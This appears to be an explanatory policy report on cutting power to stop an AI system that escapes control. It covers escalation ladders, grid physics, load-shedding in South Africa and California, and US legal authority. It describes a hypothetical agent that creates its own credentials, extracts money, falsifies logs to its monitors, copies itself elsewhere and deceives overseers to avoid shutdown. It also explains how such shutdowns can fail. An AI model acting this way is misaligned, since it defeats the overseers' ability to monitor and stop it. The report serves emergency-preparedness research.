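# Cutting power to whole regions to stop AI hardware: how it would be done, who could order it, and what large blackouts have cost

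## The proposal to cut a region's power, and the background needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized chips, most of them in data centers, and the chips stop when they lose electricity. One proposal for emergencies is therefore that the authorities could cut power to the area where an AI system is running if it escapes its operators' control and gentler measures fail. Specialists call such an emergency "loss of control". Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, use the term for cases where human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The definition excludes a criminal using an AI that follows instructions to rob a bank, because the police can deal with the criminal.

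"Pulling the plug" can mean cutting power at very different scales. At the smallest scale, someone opens the breakers that feed one data center, and nearby buildings keep their power. A regional cut blacks out a metropolitan area, a state or the territory of a grid operator (the body that balances generation and demand across an area, such as PJM in the eastern United States), including its hospitals, water pumps and phone masts. A national cut blacks out a whole country, including the government that ordered it.

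How large an area to cut depends mostly on what investigators know. If they know which building the system is running in, they need only cut power to that building. A regional cut suits a fairly narrow range of cases, in which they know only roughly where the system is running, or know the building but cannot get its supply switched off separately. Companies can turn off individual servers, but very capable systems run across many machines, and as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it, "There's no single plug to pull." If copies are also running abroad, blacking out the entire country will not stop them.

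### The last rung of the ladder

Jeff Colgan, a political scientist who directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, led a study of how a power shutdown would go in the United States. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses in six steps, with disconnection from the grid last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

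| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the firm deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or access tokens that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
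| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force disconnection from networks | Internet carriers, exchanges, the operator of the building | A single missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

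Most of the political argument about "kill switches" concerns the middle of this table. For example, the bill described in Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* would require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down at short notice, which is rung 3.

Rung 6 matters only if the earlier ones fail, and Colgan and colleagues describe four ways that could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. The people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it, so multiplying four small probabilities as if the failures were independent would give too low a figure.

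The Brown study deliberately uses an undramatic scenario, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies keep their machines. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

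The hardware in this scenario is at a known address, so the power cut could be limited to one building rather than a whole region. But the building's other tenants would lose power too, and the agent already has access to utilities, the kind of company that would have to make the cut. Colgan and colleagues conclude that even in this case, American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that the site's backup supply might keep the agent running if they did.

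They also attach a condition, in a footnote that deserves more prominence. Their analysis covers only systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. Written as an inequality, a cut has a chance only if

time to detect + time to issue the order + time until the machines actually stop < time to move elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues mention only detection and the order; this report adds the third term to account for backup power. On the left-hand side, detection and the order involve people, and backup power involves batteries. The right-hand side is close to zero for a system that has already placed a working copy elsewhere. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the places it might move to are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the place it came from.

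An agent may not have to move the model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that an agent consists of a model plus a "harness", the program that gives the model its memory and sets it to work. He said a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code and can be stored anywhere on the internet. If one company's model goes offline, the harness can connect to another company's. If he is right, a blackout at the data center running the model removes a part the agent can replace.

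### How far researchers trust the idea

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told the same newspaper that stopping an AI in one building or data center "could be trivially easy", since someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access. But he doubted that a company would have enough reason to do it. Shutting down a data center stops everything running in it and exposes the company to liability and angry customers, so a company that owes no damages for failing to act might rationally never do it.

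Vermeer is far less confident about countering a system that has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three responses: nuclear detonations in space, which would damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. He chose them because each might have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He judged none of them likely to be reliable. He explicitly excluded cutting power to data centers as too local, so his conclusion does not cover regional blackouts.

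By one of Vermeer's tests, a pulse attack is worth making only if it does more harm to the AI's ability to pursue its goals than to people's ability to survive and keep fighting back. If the AI can restore itself from backups, he argues, wrecking humanity's own computing, telecommunications and power would be extremely counterproductive. The test still applies, on a smaller scale, to a regional blackout, because the engineers hunting the system also need phones, networks and electricity.

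*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the technical means for a halt. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates halting dangerous AI development. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis call it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down an AI that is confined to data centers, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. For that case, in half a sentence in an appendix, they name switching off parts of the electrical grid as an idea for further research, alongside electromagnetic weapons and pervasive cyber weapons. The idea has an obvious gap, because an AI spread across home computers could also be running outside the area that loses power.

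Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives power a formal place in an emergency plan. (He was also a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper; this is a small field.) He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs in order to operate at global scale: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, industrial production, and the generation and distribution of power. The order is roughly that of the collateral damage from shutting each one down, with power the worst. He then sorts responses into classes by severity:

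- Class 0 covers targeted measures up to the closure of one facility.
- Class 1 covers the shutdown of computing clusters, cloud regions or networks.
- Class 2 covers the emergency shutdown of power and production, which he expects could affect billions of people through medical, food and water supplies.

Gruetzemacher sees little middle ground between closing one data center and closing many, because an incident too large to stop by closing one site probably involves copies of the AI in many places. His rule for moving to a more drastic class of response is that the incident's damage should be of the same order as the damage the response would cause. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires an estimate of the damage a blackout would do.

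He also distinguishes containing an AI from removing it. A system that loses power is likely to start again when the power returns, unless somebody has found and removed it first, so a blackout of a few hours would probably delay it by only a few hours. He suggests disabling the networks before restoring the electricity. Finding the system takes time, and each extra day without power adds to the harm.

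Proposals also differ on whether a person or an automatic trigger should cut the power. In the blog post *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) proposes fitting power inputs with mechanical breakers that have no internet connection and trip automatically, cutting power to the internet and therefore to AI. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers generally suit milder measures. Because a false alarm at Class 2 would itself be the catastrophe, he would want very strong verification and authorization at the highest political level, except where people have lost the ability to act at all.

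Supporters of energy-based controls argue that a large AI site is harder to move than software, which can be copied in moments, or chips, which can cross borders. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and a grid connection. Utilities already meter its power, and regulators already have a say over it. The supporters concede that energy controls are weak against systems that are small, hidden or abroad, and against sites that generate their own power. They value these controls as one layer among several because they think controls on electricity and controls on software are unlikely to fail for all the same reasons.

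Much of the proposal would take effect long before any emergency. To get a grid connection, operators of very large sites would have to disclose what they run and prove that their shutdown procedures work. This is a good argument for a better map of data centers but a much weaker one for blacking out regions, because a good map and a tested procedure make it possible to cut power to a single site.

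### From the power plant to the socket

A grid consists of the plants that generate electricity and the system that transmits and distributes it, as Campbell told the US Congress in *Blackout! Are we Prepared to Manage the Aftermath of a Cyber-Attack* (2016). Power leaves a plant at high voltage, to reduce the amount lost as heat, and travels along transmission lines that may run for hundreds of kilometers. At a substation, transformers lower the voltage, and circuit breakers can connect or disconnect the lines that meet there. Local distribution lines, called feeders, carry the power to streets and buildings.

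A very large data center often has its own substation, and opening the breakers there affects nobody else. A smaller one may share a feeder with homes, shops and perhaps a clinic, which would all lose power if the feeder were cut. No grid has a single switch that turns off a whole region. Operators would have to open many breakers, and the order would matter because of the physics of the grid.

Grids store very little of the electricity they carry. Generation therefore has to match load, the power that customers are drawing, from one second to the next. The rate at which alternating current cycles, 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe, shows how well the two match. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step with one another. When load exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of their motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When load drops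 away, they speed up. The initial rate of change is approximately

rate of change (Hz per second) = f × (generation − load) / (2 × H × S),

where f is the normal frequency, S the total capacity of the machines that are spinning, and H the number of seconds for which their stored motion alone could supply that capacity.

In an invented but realistic case, a 60 Hz grid has 100 gigawatts (GW) of spinning generators with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, and someone suddenly disconnects a region that draws 10 GW and generates nothing. The frequency initially rises at 60 × 10 / (2 × 4 × 100), or 0.75 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would be 3 percent too high in under two and a half seconds, near the point where protective equipment disconnects generators. In practice, automatic controls reduce the turbines' output within seconds, but the margin is small enough that a sudden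 regional cut could black out neighboring regions.

Grid operators sometimes disconnect customers on purpose, a practice called load-shedding, normally because demand exceeds supply. Texas did this in February 2021, when it could not generate enough power to meet demand during a winter storm (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). A cut aimed at an AI would remove load from a healthy grid, so operators would have to reduce generation at the same pace. If they failed to match the two and the whole grid collapsed, restoring power would be slow. Spain took up to 24 hours to re-energize its grid, according to R Street's *Low-Energy Fridays*.

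### Measuring what a blackout costs

Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a customer uses electricity. Energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the amount used over time, and one MWh is one megawatt used for an hour. A data center drawing a steady 300 MW uses 7,200 MWh in a day, while the 10 GW region in the example uses 240,000 MWh. If the whole region's power is cut for a day to stop that data center, 97 percent of the electricity withheld would have gone to other customers.

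Unserved energy is the electricity customers would have used had the power stayed on. Economists convert it into money using the value of lost load, an estimated cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) not delivered. One way to estimate this value is to ask households and firms what they would pay to avoid an outage, or what they would accept as compensation for one, though the two questions tend to get widely different answers. Another is to look at what customers spend on generators and batteries. The quickest is to divide a region's economic output by the electricity it uses. If the example region produces $2.4 billion of goods and services a day, this method gives a value of lost load of $10,000 per MWh and a cost of $2.4 billion for a one-day blackout.

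That last result is true by construction, because the method assumes that all output stops when the power does. The method overstates the loss where factories make up the work the following week, and it leaves out spoiled food and damaged equipment. Surveys mostly cover outages lasting minutes or hours, but three days without water pumps or refrigeration probably do much more than seventy-two times the harm of one hour. Multiplying a survey figure by a very large number of megawatt-hours therefore gives a precise-looking estimate for a kind of outage that most respondents were not asked about.

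Blackout deaths need a separate count because death certificates seldom name a power cut as the cause. The death of someone whose oxygen machine stopped may be recorded as lung disease, and that of someone who ran a generator indoors as carbon monoxide poisoning. Epidemiologists therefore estimate excess deaths, which are the number of people who died minus the number expected in that place and season. They get the expected number from the same weeks in earlier years, or from a statistical model that allows for trends in population, age and weather.

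The method is imprecise for short events. Suppose the example region has 7 million people, about 170 of whom die on an ordinary day. Chance typically moves that count by about 13 in either direction (the square root of 170), and swings of up to twice that, or 26, are unremarkable, so 20 deaths from a one-day blackout could be hard to distinguish from chance. Over 30 days, the expected total is 5,100 and the margin, again twice the square root, is about 143. A longer window catches delayed deaths, but 100 deaths spread over the month would still be hard to detect.

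There have been enough blackouts to learn from. Apt, Morgan and Lave (2006), in *Electricity*, found from four decades of American records that some blackouts are inevitable and that large ones had not become less frequent. Blackouts can be compared in person-days of outage, where one person-day is one person without power for one day. This unit accounts for a blackout's size and length but not its cause. Many of the worst blackouts came with a hurricane or a hard freeze, which kills people by itself, and a count of excess deaths includes those caused by the weather as well as those caused by the loss of power. Death rates from those disasters are therefore too high to apply to a deliberate cut on a mild day, unless researchers can separate the two effects.

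## How power is cut on purpose: South Africa's load-shedding and California's wildfire shutoffs

South Africa and California have both cut power to millions of people on purpose. Eskom, South Africa's state-owned utility, had too few working power stations to meet demand, so it switched off parts of the country in turn to keep the rest running. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern California, had enough electricity but cut power because it feared that its lines would start fires in high winds. A cut aimed at an AI would be closer to the Californian case, because the power supply would be working normally beforehand. But South Africa's written procedure explains more about how to carry out a cut.

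### From the control room to the street

South Africa's national energy regulator, NERSA, requires utilities to follow a code of practice, *Electricity Supply — Quality of Supply* (2024), as a condition of their licenses. Load-shedding is the last resort, after running emergency generators, calling on factories with contracts to switch off, and asking the public to use less. If these measures aren't enough, the grid operator declares a system emergency and telephones an instruction to Eskom's regional control rooms, which pass it to the cities and towns that run their own networks. The instruction gives a stage from 1 to 16, a start time, and whether large industrial customers must also cut back.

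The stage number determines how much of its load each utility cuts. Each utility divides its load beforehand into blocks, normally 16 of about equal size, and keeps one block off at a time for every stage, so all utilities cut a similar share. The blocks take turns in two-hour slots, and a full cycle lasts 32 hours.

| Stage | Share of demand off at any moment | Time each block is off per 32-hour cycle |
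|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% | 2 hours |
| 4 | about 20% | 8 hours |
| 6 | about 30% | 12 hours |
| 8 | about 40% | 16 hours |
| 16 | about 80% | 32 hours |

At Stage 16, the outages no longer rotate. Only the critical fifth of the load stays on, according to BusinessTech's *New load shedding stages for South Africa*, and everyone else is off for the whole cycle. South Africa has never used this stage, which is in effect a plan for switching off nearly a whole country without letting its grid collapse.

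Someone then has to open the breakers for each feeder in the block, and many South African municipalities still do this by hand. If a municipality given an hour's warning cannot drop at least 80 percent of its share within 15 minutes, Eskom cuts the supply to the whole municipality. American control rooms are generally better equipped. MRO, a body that oversees grid reliability in the middle of North America, describes software that shows the megawatts on every circuit in the plan, requires the operator to confirm each step and rotates the circuits after a set time. Operators practice on simulators and in regular drills.

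South African engineers chose two-hour slots to limit the surge in demand when power returns. Water heaters normally switch on at different times, but after a long cut they have all gone cold and switch on together. According to NERSA's code, the surge on urban networks can reach 180 percent of normal load after two hours. Home batteries, which many people bought because of load-shedding, add to the surge by recharging at the same time. A region that had been without power for days would probably produce a worse surge, so operators would have to reconnect it one part at a time.

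From Stage 2 upward, utilities must switch one block at a time, cutting a new block before restoring an old one, because switching them all at once makes the grid's frequency swing. Most control rooms can cut no more than four blocks and restore no more than four at each change. At higher stages, utilities can leave each block off for longer rather than switch more often.

Deep cuts also leave so little load on the network that its voltage rises and can damage equipment. Each utility therefore has to work out the stage at which rotating the outages stops being safe and it must switch off larger parts of the network, including the lines. Anyone trying to black out most of a region while keeping its hospitals on would face this problem.

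### Who keeps their power

Hospitals are on South Africa's load-shedding schedules. Those with life-support equipment must have their own backup supply, and they get a direct line to the control room in case the backup fails. Clinics do not count as critical. Police stations, fire stations and phone networks also lose power, because they share feeders with the neighborhoods around them and sparing those feeders would leave too much load connected.

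The exempt list is short:

- bulk drinking-water systems
- commuter rail, where the network allows it
- refineries and fuel pipelines
- coal mines that supply power stations, and the water systems those stations need
- electricity control rooms
- the national parliament and the president's offices.

Most of the exemptions protect the power system or other basic services. Water systems are exempt partly because they are slow to recover. A sudden stop sends pressure surges through the pipes, and a long one lets in air that can take days to remove, and until then nobody downstream gets water. NERSA's code does not exempt data centers. Those that support banking, water, electricity or telecommunications must supply their own backup power, and they may call the control room if it fails. South African data center operators therefore already plan to keep running when grid power is cut.

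American rules aim to spare more customers. The emergency operations standard for the North American grid (copy posted by PJM, 2026) requires plans for manual cuts to minimize overlap with circuits that serve loads essential to the grid's reliability. But each protected line leaves fewer lines to share the cut, and MRO's *When manual load shedding is necessary* warns that a large, fast cut may leave no lines to rotate the outages among, as happened in February 2021.

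### When relays do the cutting

If a large power station fails without warning, there is no time to order power cuts by telephone. Relays on selected feeders therefore measure the grid's frequency continuously and open the breakers when it falls too far. South Africa's scheme, the last defense against a national blackout, reacts in under a second and drops load in several steps, which are unrelated to the numbered load-shedding stages.

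Operators have to keep scheduled cuts from using up this reserve. In an example from NERSA's code, a utility has 1,600 MW of load and keeps a tenth of it, 160 MW, behind relays. After the utility cuts 200 MW by schedule, it needs 140 MW behind relays, a tenth of the remaining load. If 25 MW of the relay-controlled load was on the lines it cut, only 135 MW is left, and the utility must add 5 MW. *Technical Rationale and Justification for EOP-011-4* (2023), from NERC, which writes North American reliability standards, includes draft wording with the same purpose. It would have operators minimize the overlap between the two sets of circuits.

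These relays protect against too little generation. A cut aimed at an AI would leave the grid with too much, and disconnecting more customers would increase the excess.

### Why a large cut has to be staged

In engineers' notation, the earlier formula for how fast the frequency moves is

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where df/dt is the rate of change, f0 the normal frequency, ΔP generation minus load, H the inertia constant and S the capacity of the spinning machines.

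Suppose an operator drops 5 GW of load at once from a 60 Hz system with 100 GW of machines and an H of 4 seconds. The machines hold H × S, or 400 gigawatt-seconds, of energy. The surplus power adds 5 gigawatt-seconds every second, or 1.25 percent of that energy. The speed rises by only half that percentage, 0.625 percent per second, because the energy of a spinning mass rises with the square of its speed. The 2 in the formula accounts for this. The frequency therefore climbs at 60 × 5 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.375 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would be 3 percent too high in just under five seconds, twice as long as in the earlier 10 GW example.

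If automatic controls respond too little, or too many generators disconnect together, the surplus becomes a shortage. The frequency then falls, and the relays start switching off customers in places nobody meant to cut.

ΔP is the net change, so the region's own power stations count. If a region uses 10 GW and generates 6 GW, separating it leaves the rest of the grid with a surplus of 4 GW. If it generates 12 GW, the rest of the grid is 2 GW short and the frequency falls. So before opening the breakers, an operator would have to know how much power the lines at the region's border are carrying, and ideally bring that close to zero.

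The same 5 GW could instead be cut gradually, in 20 blocks of 250 MW, one every 90 seconds. Each block would initially raise the frequency by only about 0.02 Hz per second, and power stations across the system would have to reduce output by an average of 167 MW a minute, less than 0.2 percent of their combined rating. The whole cut would take half an hour, the same time South African utilities get to carry out a new stage of load-shedding. That is quick for a power system, but it may be too slow to stop software that can copy itself to another site.

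If there is no time to follow the load-shedding schedule, South Africa's grid operator can open breakers itself and disconnect large areas at high voltage. It would do this when the grid was already short of generation, because cutting demand then brings the system back toward balance, whereas doing so on a healthy grid would unbalance it.

### South Africa's worst years, and the recovery

South Africa introduced national load-shedding in 2008. The first edition of its load-shedding code, in 2010, stopped at Stage 4. Eskom needed Stage 6 in 2019, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa now has 16 stages of load shedding*, and the regulator approved the 16-stage version in 2024. Load-shedding was worst in 2022 and 2023. In the financial year to March 2023, Eskom's power stations were available to generate only 54.55 percent of the time, according to The Citizen's *Lights on this winter*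 (2026).

In April 2023, South Africans argued over whether Eskom had secretly gone to Stage 8 load-shedding. Under the older system, each stage represented up to 1,000 MW of cuts. Eskom told Daily Maverick (2023) that it had cut 5,719 MW from ordinary customers, which made it Stage 6, and that large industrial customers had reduced their own use by another 1,353 MW, for a total of 7,072 MW. The industrial reductions do not rotate, so a factory that has to cut back for 36 hours does so the whole time.

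If the Stage 6 cut had lasted 24 hours, it would have left about 137,000 MWh unserved. South Africa's economy produces very roughly $1,900 of output for every megawatt-hour it uses, so the output method gives a loss of about $260 million for the day. The true loss could be well below that, because customers had published schedules, and a bakery that knows it will lose power from ten until noon can bake at six. But the method leaves out the cost of preparing for cuts, which in South Africa was large. Eskom's diesel bill, mostly a cost of avoiding deeper cuts, was about R6.4 billion in the year to March 2026. The Citizen reports that this was R26.9 billion less than three years earlier, so the earlier bill was about R33 billion, not counting what households and firms spent on their own batteries and generators.

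The effect on health is harder to measure. Estimating excess deaths requires a normal period for comparison, and South Africa had no good one, because the cuts rotated through most of the country for months and the preceding years included the Covid-19 pandemic. The schedules do show who was most exposed. At Stage 6 on the current schedule, a clinic without a generator would lose power for an average of nine hours a day. Traffic lights go out with the streets around them, and the code recommends batteries at the busiest intersections that last at least four hours. Sewage pumps are normally on the schedule too, and utilities must coordinate the cuts along a line of pumping stations to avoid spills.

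Load-shedding has since stopped, mainly because power stations break down less, and the last cuts were in May 2025. *Eskom continues progress under Generation Recovery Plan* (2026), from the government's news agency, SAnews, reports 26 hours of load-shedding over four days in the financial year that began in April 2025. By late November 2026, South Africa had gone more than 550 days without load-shedding, and Eskom reported a surplus of 4,274 MW, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Eskom still cuts power to some neighborhoods where illegal connections could damage local equipment, but the number of customers affected has fallen from about 1.69 million to 102,551. Eskom warns that national shortages could return in 2029 or 2030 if new power stations are late.

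South Africa's experience shows that utilities can repeatedly switch off a large part of national demand without losing the grid, even with old equipment and some manual switching. But they were cutting load that the grid could not supply, on published schedules, and restoring most customers within hours. Ukraine has also relied on scheduled cuts during the war. An AI shutdown could not rotate between areas, because the machines would start again when their power came back.

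### California's wildfire shutoffs

In November 2018 a PG&E line sparked the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed the town of Paradise. The following year PG&E much more widely used what California calls public safety power shutoffs, in which a utility switches off lines before dangerous winds arrive. The utility makes the decision itself, without going through the governor or a court. PG&E (2019) reported that a designated officer in its emergency center made the decision for a June 2019 shutoff that affected about 22,000 customers.

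The shutoff of October 9 was more than thirty times larger. PG&E cut power in phases and counted 735,440 affected customers in 35 counties. A customer is an account, which may be a household or a business. The state regulator, CPUC (2019), estimated that about 2 million people lost power. PG&E first reported 728,980 customers and corrected the figure twice. The corrections were small, but they show that a utility may not know exactly which customers it has cut off, even when it planned the shutoff days ahead.

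Two more wind events followed, on October 26 and 29. At the peak, nearly 1 million customers in 38 counties had no power, and some went without it for as long as a week, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). Much of a long shutoff comes after the wind has dropped, because crews have to inspect the lines for fallen branches and broken equipment before switching them back on. A damaged line could start a fire. PG&E reported that the first of these wind events ended on October 28, the day before the next began, which left little time for inspections. The regulator had already told the company to aim to restore power within 12 hours, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019).

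A power cut to stop an AI could happen without a windstorm, so crews might have much less to inspect before restoring power. They would still have to handle the surge in demand when power returned, and they would have to wait to restore it until someone had dealt with the AI hardware.

#### Warning the people at risk

CPUC's *Decision Adopting De-Energization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines* (2019) set California's rules on notice that June, before the shutoffs described here. PG&E sent automated calls, texts and emails, and called registered medical customers every hour until they confirmed. In a shutoff on October 5 and 6 that affected 11,609 customers, PG&E also sent staff to knock on the doors of medical customers who had not replied.

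This did not work well enough at the larger scale. PG&E failed to notify tens of thousands of customers, including hundreds who relied on powered medical devices to stay alive, and many people could not load its website for days. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that California's Public Advocates Office, an independent watchdog within the regulator, called this "a major public safety failure" and pointed to the danger for people who use powered wheelchairs, iron lungs and dialysis machines. The immediate danger is that a device's battery can run out long before even a brief shutoff ends.

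A cut against an AI would probably come with less notice than PG&E gave, and perhaps none. PG&E had a weather forecast and several days to prepare. Calls and texts to a million households cannot stay secret, so a warning that let people charge their oxygen equipment would also reach an AI monitoring the network. The authorities would have to choose between giving the AI time to move elsewhere and leaving medically vulnerable people unprepared. Crews ready with portable batteries would reduce the harm, but only if the utility already knew where those people lived.

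#### Penalties and costs

The watchdog asked for a fine of nearly $166 million. CPUC (2021) announced a $106 million penalty for violating the guidelines. PG&E's shareholders had already paid $86 million in bill credits, which reduced the net penalty to $20 million. Part of that went to a program that supplies portable backup batteries.

The credits don't measure the damage. Divided among the 735,440 customers affected by the October 9 shutoff, they would come to about $117 each. California's output in 2019 was roughly $210 per resident per day, so the estimated loss is a little over $400 million for each full day that 2 million people were without power. As in South Africa, the output method gives only a rough figure. Those 2 million people are less than a third of the 7 million in the example region used earlier.

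By 2025, California's utilities still used shutoffs but could target them more narrowly. They had installed more weather stations and more remotely operated switches, which let them cut power to shorter stretches of line. They had also set many lines to trip within a fraction of a second when something touches them, which prevents some fires without a planned shutoff but causes outages without warning. The extra switches are the most useful of these changes for stopping a particular set of machines, because a utility that can isolate a short stretch of line has less reason to black out the surrounding county.

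## Who may order the power off

PG&E's officers and South Africa's grid operator can order power cuts on their own authority because regulators have already set out when they may. American, British and European legislators wrote their emergency electricity laws for shortages, storms, wars and attacks on the grid. An official who wanted to cut power to an AI would have to fit the case into one of those categories. This is one reason Colgan and colleagues concluded that American officials could not lawfully act fast enough.

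In the United States, the Federal Power Act of 1935 gives the federal government authority over wholesale electricity sales and the high-voltage lines that carry power between states. States regulate power plants, local wires and sales to homes and businesses. A data center is a customer, so its utility and its state would normally handle cutting it off. Two provisions of the act let the federal government intervene in an emergency.

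### The federal power to order electricity delivered

During a war or an electricity emergency, Section 202(c) lets the Department of Energy (DOE) order temporary connections between facilities. DOE may also order, in the words of the U.S. Code, "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as it thinks will best meet the emergency and serve the public. An emergency can come from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or from "other causes". DOE can issue these orders without notice or a hearing.

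Someone who wanted a blackout could argue that this wording allows one. The word "such" lets DOE choose how much power goes where, and if DOE directs a utility's whole supply to some customers, the others get none. The phrase "other causes" is open-ended. A later paragraph protects companies that obey an order for their omissions as well as their actions, so Congress apparently expected some orders to stop companies from doing things.

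The case against is stronger. Section 202(c) exists to relieve electricity shortages, and a deliberate blackout would create one. The actions it lists are generating, delivering, interchanging and transmitting, which are all ways of supplying electricity, and the list does not include disconnecting anyone. The protection for omissions concerns environmental law, where the omission might be a plant's failure to run its pollution controls. DOE's rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981), define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Utilities, governors and state regulators may apply for an order, but the applicant must show that it cannot maintain adequate service without more power, which nobody could truthfully show in order to black out a region with plenty of electricity.

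DOE issued 21 orders under this power between 1977 and 2024, mostly for heat waves, cold snaps and storms, and 61 in the last two years, according to the National Law Review. The shortest use described in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* covered four hours on each of two days during a Texas heat wave in September 2023. The longest ran from June 2017 to March 2019, while a company in Virginia built a transmission facility. POWER (2026) sorts the orders since May 2025 into two kinds, both of which add to the supply of electricity. One keeps power plants open past their planned closing dates, and the other lets generators exceed their normal operating or pollution limits.

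In September 2026 a federal appeals court narrowed DOE's authority in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Consumers Energy had planned to close J.H. Campbell, its coal-fired plant in Michigan, at the end of May 2025, and the state regulator and the regional grid operator, MISO, had both approved the closure. About a week before the planned closure, DOE ordered the company and MISO to keep the plant available for 90 days. Michigan and others challenged the order, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck it down.

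The panel called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop" behind two milder tools: voluntary coordination between utilities in a region, and orders to connect or share power, which a state regulator or utility must request and which require an opportunity for a hearing. The panel defined an emergency as "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular", so DOE must find that the responsible state has not acted, and will not act, in time. The danger itself can be years away, as in the panel's example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that might fail in three years unless someone acted now. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the panel's objection that DOE's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that the statute does not support.

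An AI that is stealing money or copying itself into other data centers does not by itself threaten the grid's reliability, so it would not meet this definition. An AI attacking power plants might meet it, but the obvious order then would be for replacement power. DOE could also expect less deference from courts, which now judge for themselves whether an emergency is genuine, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), a law firm's note.

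The ruling has not stopped DOE, which has asked the full court to rehear the case. DOE had argued in a March 2026 brief that Congress defined emergencies broadly and left it wide discretion, according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the rehearing request, according to Lotshaw (2026), *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*, and Michigan opposes it. In mid-November DOE issued its seventh order for the Campbell plant, effective until February 12, 2027. A utility that received a section 202(c) order to cut power would have to decide within hours whether to obey, knowing that a court had recently found that DOE exceeded its authority under the same provision.

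### The federal power to protect the grid from attack

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a 2018 study, describes it as giving the energy secretary "vast new authorities" over power companies when an attack is under way or imminent. It applies in a "grid security emergency", which the U.S. Code defines as the occurrence or imminent danger of either of these:

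- a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, or a solar storm, that disrupts the electronics the high-voltage grid depends on and significantly harms its reliability
- a direct physical attack on critical parts of that grid that significantly harms its reliability.

The president must first identify the emergency in writing and promptly notify Congress. The energy secretary may then order whatever "emergency measures" the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. That phrase is much broader than the list in section 202(c) and does not rule out disconnecting a customer. The order can bind NERC, its regional bodies, and any owner, operator or user of critical parts of the high-voltage grid. A large data center connected directly to that grid is arguably a user, so the secretary might be able to order it to stop drawing power without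 going through the utility.

An AI incident would qualify only if it endangered the grid. If the agent in the Brown study's scenario used its access to utilities to reach the controls of power plants or high-voltage lines, and an outage looked imminent, the president would have a good case. But lawyers could argue over whether software can commit a "malicious act", because "malicious" normally implies a state of mind. An agent that extorted money from hospitals or helped someone design a pathogen would not qualify unless it also threatened the grid.

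The order would also have to be meant to protect the grid. Disconnecting the one data center an attack was coming from could plausibly do that, but blacking out a whole region would do so only in unusual circumstances, for example if engineers had to separate a compromised area to save its neighbors.

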